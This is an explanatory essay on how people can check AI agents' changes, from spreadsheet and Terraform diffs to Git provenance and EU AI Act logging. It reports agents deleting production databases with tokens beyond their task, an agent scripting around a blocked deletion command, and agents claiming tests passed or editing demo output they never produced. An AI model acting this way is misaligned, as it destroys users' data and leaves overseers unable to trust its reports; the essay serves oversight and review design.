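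Converting the files to CSV doesn't help much. The diff shows seven changed rows, including a total that went from 3740 to 3713, but CSV files normally contain the results of formulas, not the formulas themselves. If a script changes the costs without recalculating the workbook, a tool that reads stored results may still show October's total until Excel recalculates it.

A comparison of formulas shows the mistake at once. Microsoft's *Overview of Spreadsheet Compare* describes a program that compares two workbooks cell by cell and can show only one type of difference. If the owner selects formulas, only one difference remains, in a cell that the agent had no reason to edit. The program can also look for totals that were typed in instead of calculated. It comes only with certain business versions of Office, so a small shop may not have it. An agent could easily write a script that lists every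 formula in both files and compares the lists, but the owner would have to be sure that the script read the files.

The same comparison can miss an almost identical mistake. If the agent adds Italy in row 8 and moves the total to row 9 but leaves the formula as =SUM(B2:B7), the total is again one row short. Because the formula is unchanged, the comparison shows only a new row and a moved total, and the owner has to notice that the formula should have changed. A fixed rule, such as requiring every total to cover all the rows above it, would catch both mistakes.

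Excel also keeps a list of edits from the past 365 days, which shows who changed a cell, when, and what it contained before, according to Microsoft's *Show changes made in a workbook*. Microsoft's *Get help with Show Changes in Excel* says the list covers values and formulas but not charts, PivotTables, formatting, or hidden and filtered rows. If the agent hid Sweden's row, the list wouldn't show it. Editing the workbook in an older version of Excel clears the list.

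When the Show Changes feature was new in 2021, SF Magazine's *Excel Show Changes Debuts* reported that it didn't log changes made by macros, the small programs that automate work in Excel. Microsoft may have changed this since, so if an agent edits workbooks through scripts, it's worth making a test edit to check whether it appears in the list.

### How many spreadsheet errors people find

Researchers often study spreadsheet errors by asking people to inspect a workbook with planted errors. Raymond Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) summarizes nine such experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, in which people found 60% of the errors on average. Of 14 errors that varied in complexity, half had detection rates below 40% and three had rates below 10%. Proofreaders of ordinary text do somewhat better, catching 81% of simple spelling errors and 66%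 of more complex ones.

Panko distinguishes mechanical errors, such as pointing to the wrong cell, from logic errors and omissions. In one experiment where participants built spreadsheets themselves, 23% of their errors were mechanical, 45% were logic errors and 31% were omissions. The short range in the November file is a mechanical error, the kind that a formula comparison exposes well. Omissions are especially hard to find because there may be no incorrect cell to notice. This would be the case if the owner forgot that returned parcels also cost postage. Agents may make a different mix of errors, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what comparison tools can catch.

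Panko also tested teams in a 1999 experiment. Students inspected a spreadsheet alone and then met in groups of three, and the groups found 83% of the errors. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) repeated only the individual inspections and calculated that trios pooling their results would have corrected 81% of the errors, averaged over every possible trio. It also reports that Panko's groups gained only from pooling what their members had already found. Three colleagues could therefore inspect a workbook separately and combine their lists without meeting.

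A third reader adds less than one might expect. If each person finds 60% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, three people should together find

1 - 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 94%

The actual figures are more than ten points lower, probably because people tend to overlook the same errors. Programmers show this pattern too. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites an experiment in which individuals found 23% of the errors planted in code and groups of three found 44%. The groups would have found about 54% if their members' misses had been unrelated. For the shop's workbook, giving one reader a formula comparison may well catch more errors than adding a second reader who looks at the same screen.

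The participants in these experiments inspected a finished workbook with no earlier version to compare it with, and many were students with moderate Excel skills. The 60% is therefore the nearest available figure for people checking an agent's new spreadsheet, but it doesn't show how much a comparison with the earlier version would help them check an agent's edits to an existing one.

### Notebooks

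A computational notebook combines code, text and results in one document, and analysts use it much as others use a spreadsheet. Jupyter, the best-known notebook program, saves notebooks as JSON. The file contains each block of code, a number showing when it ran relative to the others, and its results, including charts saved as very long strings of characters. Rerunning an unchanged notebook can therefore produce a large diff.

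One remedy is a comparison tool built for notebooks, such as the open-source nbdime, which compares them block by block, can ignore the run numbers and shows charts as pictures. Another is to delete the stored results before each commit, which leaves a small diff of the code. A third is to use Jupytext to save the notebook as an ordinary script, with comments marking where each block begins, so that any diff tool can compare versions.

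The last two remedies remove the results, which are often what the reader cares about. If an agent's notebook works out the lowest threshold at which free delivery pays for itself, the owner wants to see the number and the chart. But stored results can be misleading, because people and agents can run the notebook's code blocks in any order and edit them afterwards, so a chart may come from code that no longer exists. It is safer to review the script as text, have a program run it from top to bottom, and read the results of that run.

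### Drawings, slides and 3D models

Many drawings are text already. SVG, a common format for web graphics, describes each shape and label in XML. Suppose the shop's home page has an SVG banner 300 pixels wide, and the agent updates it:

```
-<text x="20" y="40" font-size="18">Free delivery from 50 euros</text>
+<text x="20" y="40" font-size="18">Free delivery on orders of 40 euros or more</text>
```

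The diff is short and the new wording is correct, but the new label runs off the edge of the banner, so customers see only the first part. SVG doesn't wrap text automatically, and the label needs about 390 pixels at roughly 9 pixels per character. The owner would notice the problem immediately in a picture, but would have to estimate the label's width to find it in the diff. Slide files have the same problem because they record text and positions, but a reader can't easily tell from them whether a title covers a chart.

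A text diff can show a change that is hard to see in an image. Designers can describe a 3D part in code, with a line such as "wall = 3" for the wall thickness in millimetres. If an agent changes the 3 to a 2, the part looks almost the same in an image but may break in use. The reviewer therefore needs the diff and images of both versions, preferably from the same angle and at the same size.

Text also has to describe the drawing in terms that people understand. PostScript, an older language for printed pages, consists largely of ordinary characters, yet Git's manual warns that PostScript diffs are often "noisy and meaningless". For photographs and other images made of pixels, Git can compare only the information stored with the picture. In the handbook's example, the diff shows that a new image is 24 kB larger and 62 pixels shorter, but not what is in the picture.

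The images should come from the program that will produce the final result. The command-line tools by Yang and colleagues publish such previews, and their tests open the exported file and check properties such as its pixels or the length of a video. Xie and Chen also produce an image from the program's current state after each step, so that people can follow work done without the screen. If the agent drew its own illustration of the change, the owner would again be trusting the agent's account.

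### Markdown or HTML for plans and reports

Agents also write many documents that people only read, such as plans, summaries and explanations of code. Most are in Markdown. In May 2026, Thariq Shihipar, who leads engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code team, argued for using HTML instead. InfoQ's *Anthropic Lead* (2026) quotes him as finding it "difficult to read a Markdown file of more than a hundred lines". An HTML page can have diagrams, colours, tabs and controls. A companion gallery, *The unreasonable effectiveness of HTML*, has twenty examples, including plans and code reviews.

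Shihipar's best argument for HTML is that people don't read long Markdown files. He noticed that he was reading Claude's plans less closely, and says HTML helps him "feel much more in the loop". He also rarely edits these files by hand any more, so it matters less to him that Markdown is easier to edit.

The developer Simon Willison was partly persuaded. He had asked for Markdown since the days when GPT-4 could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time and HTML's extra tags used up too much of that space (Willison, 2026, *Using Claude Code*). Newer models have far more room.

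Critics object that HTML takes two to four times as long to generate and that its diffs are noisy and hard to review. Shihipar concedes both points. If an agent changes one number and also rearranges the page, a reviewer can miss the number among hundreds of changed tags. InfoQ also reports worries about security. Unlike a Markdown file in a text editor, a web page can run scripts as soon as someone opens it, so an agent that has read a malicious website could be tricked into writing a page that sends data elsewhere.

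Another reply is that the documents are too long. In *Be careful what you make easier*, jmduke argues that the right response to an unread plan is to make it shorter and denser, since making 600 lines more pleasant to skim doesn't reduce their number. This is good advice when a shorter plan is possible. The shop's new threshold needs a plan of three lines, but moving the whole shop to new software may need hundreds.

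The participants argue from experience and don't report how many mistakes readers caught in either format. Feeling in the loop is weak evidence that readers catch more mistakes, because in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and her co-authors, people with a clearer display caught no more wrong answers and were more confident when they missed one. A fair test would be to plant the same errors in Markdown and HTML versions of a long plan, give each version to a different group, and count how many errors each group catches and how many people read to the end.

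Diffs matter only for documents with more than one version, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. An explanation that the owner reads once and throws away can be in HTML without much loss. A plan that agents will follow for months needs a readable diff, because someone has to notice if a later edit removes the instruction to leave the tax setting alone. Shihipar uses HTML for such specifications too, but the critics have the better argument there.

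Shihipar suggests asking Claude to explain a code change on an HTML page that shows the actual diff, with notes in the margin and colours showing how severe each problem is. This could be much easier to read than a plain diff, but Git should still compute the diff and a program should insert it into the page, so that only the notes come from the model.

Long-lived documents can exist in both Markdown and HTML. *Text is Thought, and Thought is Holy* (Miessler, 2026) proposes keeping the Markdown file as the authoritative version and having a program build an attractive HTML page from it after every commit. The owner reads the page and approves the diff of the Markdown. The page can then contain only what Markdown can express or what the program can add by fixed rules, which excludes many of the custom diagrams and controls that Shihipar likes. If a model designs the page from scratch each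 time, it can include them, but the owner can no longer be sure that the page matches the text they approved.

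## What does a comparison of files leave out?

A diff shows how a set of files changed. It doesn't show what a running system will do when it loads the new version, why the agent made the change, or what else the agent did. If an agent emails an online shop's customers or deletes the shop's database with a command, the diff may be empty. Version control records an author's name with each change, but any program can fill in that name.

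### A one-line edit that deletes a database

Suppose the shop runs on Amazon's cloud and the owner manages it with Terraform, a widely used tool for this purpose. Terraform works from a declarative configuration, a set of text files that describe what should exist, such as a database with 50 gigabytes of storage. The program then works out which commands will bring that about. Before running them, it can produce a plan preview, a computed list of what the change would do to the running system. The command "terraform plan" does this in four steps:

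1. Terraform reads the configuration files.
2. It reads its state file, a record of the real databases, servers and other resources that it manages.
3. It asks Amazon for the current settings of everything in that record.
4. It compares these settings with the configuration and lists what it would create, change, delete or replace.

A second command, "terraform apply", makes the changes. It first shows the list and waits for the user to type "yes", unless someone has switched on automatic approval.

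Now the owner asks an agent to improve the shop's security, and the agent proposes to encrypt the database that holds the orders:

```
 resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
   allocated_storage = 50
-  storage_encrypted = false
+  storage_encrypted = true
```

A reviewer would probably approve this within seconds. The plan preview, slightly shortened, looks very different:

```
# aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
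-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ endpoint          = "orders.example:3306" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The sign -/+ means that Terraform would delete the database and then create a new one. Amazon can't encrypt an existing database in place, so the new one would be encrypted and empty. The safe way is to make an encrypted copy from a backup and switch the shop to it. The diff shows none of this, because the encryption rule is part of Amazon's service and isn't in the shop's files.

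A program can run the preview for every pull request and post the result beside the diff. It can also require a person's approval whenever the preview contains a deletion. Checking for deletions automatically is much easier than checking whether an edit is sensible.

The reviewer still needs the diff. Terraform's "prevent_destroy" setting stops it from deleting a particular resource. If the agent removed that setting in the same edit, the diff would show the removal but the preview wouldn't.

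### When the preview is wrong

A preview depends on the state file. If the file is missing, Terraform treats everything as new and plans to build the whole shop again. The preview also can't show anything that someone created by hand and never added to the file.

Changes made outside Terraform cause a subtler problem. Suppose an employee uses Amazon's website to add two web servers to the existing two before a busy weekend. The next preview will include a reduction from four to two, even if the agent's edit had nothing to do with servers. If the employee adds the servers after the owner has read the preview, the owner never sees that line. If the agent then runs "terraform apply" with automatic approval, Terraform computes a new plan and removes two servers. To prevent this, the owner can save the approved plan to a file and have Terraform apply that file. Terraform rejects a saved plan if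 the state file has changed since the plan was created.

Some values don't exist until the change is under way. In the example, Amazon assigns the new database's address only when it creates the database, so the preview shows "(known after apply)". If a firewall rule depends on such a value, the reviewer has to approve the rule without knowing which address it will let in.

A preview also can't guarantee that every step will work. Amazon may refuse the third of five steps because the account has reached a limit, and Terraform doesn't undo the first two. The list covers only what Terraform manages. Amazon's automatic backups of a database have no entry of their own, although by default Amazon deletes them along with the database.

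### Two deletions in 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Alexey Grigorev describes losing a live system on 26 February 2026. Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses, and was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. Claude advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he put the new site into the existing Terraform setup to save a little money each month.

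Grigorev had recently changed computers and the state file was still on the old one, so Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. In *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview about the incident, he recalls that the preview listed about a hundred new resources when he expected five or six. But he had switched off Claude Code's permission checks, and Claude Code was making the changes while he was still thinking about the number.

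Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive with the old state file to the new computer. He didn't notice when Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. Claude then proposed "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, as a simpler way to clean up, and he let it go ahead. The state file now described the live course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later.

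The preview was a good warning even though it was wrong about what existed. "terraform destroy" produces a similar list, which this time should have included the live database. But according to Grigorev's timeline, the command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform didn't wait for anyone to read the list. A diff of the configuration files wouldn't have helped, because the command doesn't change them.

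In the other case, the agent used a route with no preview. Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test system when its login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent the deletion command. The volume held the live database and its backups. The next morning, rental firms had no record of bookings for the customers arriving at their counters.

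Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, complicates the case for preferring text commands to screens. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The website also collects changes and shows them as a diff before they take effect. The programming interface that the agent used had neither safeguard, and the deletion took effect at once. Railway later recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions by either route.

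The agent's command was one short, readable request, but it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a reader couldn't have told that it meant the live database. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the general trade-off in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*: commands are often easier to log than clicks, but a single command can affect much more.

Two dramatic cases don't show how common such accidents are. In the coding sessions studied by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Many of these were probably harmless, since agents often delete temporary files.

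Both cases suggest limiting what the agent can reach, because a preview shows only the changes made through the tool it covers. PocketOS created its token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete live data. Grigorev now reads every plan and runs the commands himself. He doubts that blocking particular commands is enough, and mentions a post about an agent that wasn't allowed to use the usual deletion command and wrote a Python script to do the same thing. He thinks an agent shouldn't have any access to the live database, though he accepts some of that risk in his own one-person project.

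### Sending and paying

Emails and payments have no configuration file to preview. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to tell all customers about the new delivery threshold and to refund the delivery charge on every order of 40 to 50 euros placed this week.

For the email, the agent can save a draft message and the list of recipients as files, and a separate program sends the email once the owner approves. The owner should check both files, since a correct message can still go to the wrong 10,000 people.

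A dry run suits the refunds better. The program goes through every step except the payment and prints what it would have done, for example 212 refunds of 4.90 euros, totalling 1,038.80 euros. If the agent had used the price of each order instead of the delivery charge, the total would be around 9,500 euros, and the owner would notice without checking each customer.

A dry run can be wrong for much the same reasons as a plan preview. A card may expire before the real run, or the payment service may apply a check that the dry run skipped. If the agent wrote the script, a mistake in the dry-run option could also send real money, so the first dry run should not have the password for the payment service.

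Approval has to cover the exact action. If the agent can edit the recipient list after the owner says yes, it could send files to people the owner never approved. The harness can prevent this by hashing the approved files and refusing to send files with any other hash. Payments need another precaution because, when a connection fails just after a payment, the agent may not know whether it went through and may try again. Many payment services accept a unique identifier with each request and don't pay twice for the same identifier.

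These controls must be outside the model. PocketOS's agent ran a destructive command despite written rules against doing so unless asked. Crane argues that a dangerous action should require a confirmation that the agent can't complete by itself, such as a message to someone's phone. A delay like Railway's is an alternative that doesn't interrupt anyone. It works well for deletions, and a newsletter can wait an hour, but a customer may not want to wait 48 hours for a refund.

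### What Git can prove

After a change, an auditor wants to know whether the history is intact and who made each change. Git protects the history with hashes. The record of a commit looks like this, with the hashes shortened:

```
tree 8f3a61c
parent 41c97de
author Shop owner <owner@shop.example> 1796115600 +0000
committer Shop owner <owner@shop.example> 1796115600 +0000

Lower free delivery threshold to 40
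```

The first line is a hash that stands for the contents of all the files. The second is the identifier of the previous commit. The long number is the time, in seconds since the start of 1970. Git computes the new commit's own identifier by hashing this whole record:

id(commit) = H(files, id(previous commit), names, dates, message)

Suppose there are three commits, A, B and C, where B contains A's identifier and C contains B's. If someone secretly alters a file in A, A's identifier changes and no longer matches the one in B. Correcting B changes B's identifier, so C has to be corrected too, which changes C's identifier. If the owner saved C's original identifier somewhere safe, comparing it with the current one will show that something earlier has changed. The older hash function that most projects still use has known weaknesses, but Git detects the known attacks and also supports a stronger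 function.

The chain proves that the files, messages and order of commits behind an identifier haven't changed since someone recorded that identifier. It doesn't prove that the names and dates are true, because Git takes the name from a setting that anyone can edit. It also doesn't prove that nothing is missing. An agent with enough permission can replace the shop's history with a different, consistent chain, and only someone with a copy of the old identifiers will notice. Hosting services such as GitHub can block such replacements on important branches.

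Signed commits help show who made a change. The signer's computer uses a secret key to compute a signature from the commit's record, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone or something with access to the secret key signed exactly this commit. Because the record contains the previous commit's identifier, the signature also covers the earlier history, which the signer may never have read.

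An agent that works on the owner's laptop may be able to sign commits with the owner's key, which then look as if the owner had made them. An agent that logs in to the shop's administration screen with the owner's account causes the same confusion. The remedy is to give the agent its own account and key, and to keep the owner's key on a device that requires a touch before each signature.

### Recording why

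Commit messages are supposed to explain a change, but an agent usually writes its own. In *Version Control Wasn't Built for Agents*, Yurii Rashkovskii points out that Git doesn't record what the agent had read when it made a change. He wants version control to store provenance, the record of who or what made a change, when, on whose instruction and from what information.

Rashkovskii would store this as a graph. For the delivery threshold, the graph would link the owner's request and the files the agent read to the agent's interpretation of the task, and that interpretation to the edit. If the shop started giving free delivery at 40 cents, an auditor could trace back from the edit and see whether the agent had opened the part of the file that sets the currency.

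He considers the agent's interpretation more important than the user's original words, because the agent acted on the interpretation. For an audit, this seems wrong. If the user wrote "leave tax alone" and the agent's interpretation dropped that instruction, only someone who has both texts can see the mistake. The links in the graph also need care, because a harness can record that the agent opened a file before an edit, but not whether the file influenced the edit.

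A simpler approach is to save the whole session and link it to the commits it produced. Developers already do this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a collection of 5,851 sessions and 14,459 commits from 205 repositories, gathered with a tool that records sessions during ordinary work. If a team also puts a hash of the session record in the commit message, later changes to the record will be detectable. But session records can contain passwords and customers' data, so a team has to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

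Other proposals mark individual lines. Some agents already name themselves as co-author in the commit message, but this covers the whole commit and is easy to remove. In January 2026, Cursor published Agent Trace, a draft format that records whether a person or an AI wrote each range of lines, and can link the range to the model and the conversation. The open-source project Git AI keeps similar information in Git's notes, which attach text to a commit without changing its identifier. That is convenient, but it also lets someone change the notes without breaking the chain of hashes.

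Marks that show whether a person or an agent wrote each line are hardest to interpret where both have edited the same line. If an agent writes a line that sets a threshold at 50 and the owner corrects it to 40, neither "human" nor "AI" is quite the right label. The marks could help a team find every line written by a model that turned out to have a particular fault. They are less useful for deciding what to review, because a line the owner typed in a hurry can be as wrong as one an agent wrote.

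### Why the agent's summary is not enough

The most convenient record is the message that an agent writes when it finishes. In their September 2026 study, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the agents' stated plans and the harnesses' logs. They found that a message refers to only about one action in eleven, but any readable summary would score badly on this measure. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical message made four claims. Because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, four accurate claims could cover no more than 4 of 59 actions, or 7%.

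It is more worrying that a summary can describe the plan instead of the work. To measure this, the researchers turned each plan, log and message into a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then used the longest common subsequence (LCS), the same idea that underlies a diff. If R is the sequence in the message and X is either the plan or the log, the overlap is

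C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) / |R|

where |R| is the number of actions in the message. Suppose an agent plans to read the settings file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but skips the tests, then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported actions are in the plan, so C(R, plan) = 2/2 = 1. Only one is in the log, so C(R, log) = 1/2. The message resembles the plan more than it resembles what happened.

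In the median session, the two overlaps were equal. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its message resembled the plan rather than the log, with a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. The method may produce part of this correlation, because a log that lacks some kind of action scores low against both the plan and the message. Agents dropped 28% of their planned steps on average. Departing from the plan wasn't a sign of bad work, since developers were no more likely to correct the code when an agent had strayed further.

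One agent in the study reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported creating a pull request, but its log contained no such command. We can't tell from the study how often agents make unsupported claims like these, because the AI model that checked the claims agreed with a human reader on only 56% of a sample of 99.

The same caution applies to an agent's explanation of an accident. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. That may be true, but the model wrote this explanation after the deletion, and the explanation is no more reliable than any other summary.

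Software computes the diff from the files, and the harness logs each action as it happens, so neither record depends on the model's account. The model's summary is still useful as a list of things to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that review tools mark every claimed result that no logged action could have verified. For example, a tool would mark "All tests pass" if no test had run.

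### Documents built from commands that ran

A summary can also include evidence. *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they've built* (Willison, 2026) presents a small tool for this called Showboat. The agent writes its comments as usual, but to demonstrate something, it gives Showboat a command. Showboat runs the command and adds it and its actual output to a Markdown document. For the shop, the document could show a test order of 45 euros and a delivery charge of zero.

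The document is an ordinary text file, so the agent can also edit it directly. Willison has seen agents do this, so the output in the document may be invented. According to its help text, Showboat can rerun all the commands and compare the results, which would expose most such edits if someone other than the agent ran the check. But the check also reports a difference whenever an output contains the current time, and rerunning a command that places an order would place a second order.

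Even a genuine demonstration covers only the cases the agent chose. An order of 45 euros passes whether the threshold is 40 euros or 40 cents, so the owner should ask for a case that ought to fail, such as an order of 39 euros.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this record-keeping, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or assessing whether someone can repay a loan, and AI built into products covered by the EU safety rules listed in Annex I, such as lifts. An agent that edits the shop's delivery settings would not normally be high-risk, but one that ranks its job applicants would be.

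*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, does the article list specific contents, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished compliance guide from the company Bauer Group, goes beyond the article by presenting that list as the minimum for every high-risk system. The guide also notes that organisations using such systems must keep the logs for at least six months.

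Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions and remain aware that they may rely on it too much (text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). They must also be able to intervene and to override or reverse its output. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind take little account of whether people can realistically do all this at every decision.

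Neither duty applies yet, because a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed both, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards that should spell out the details are still unfinished. Article 12 doesn't mention hashes, signatures or any other protection against someone editing the logs later.
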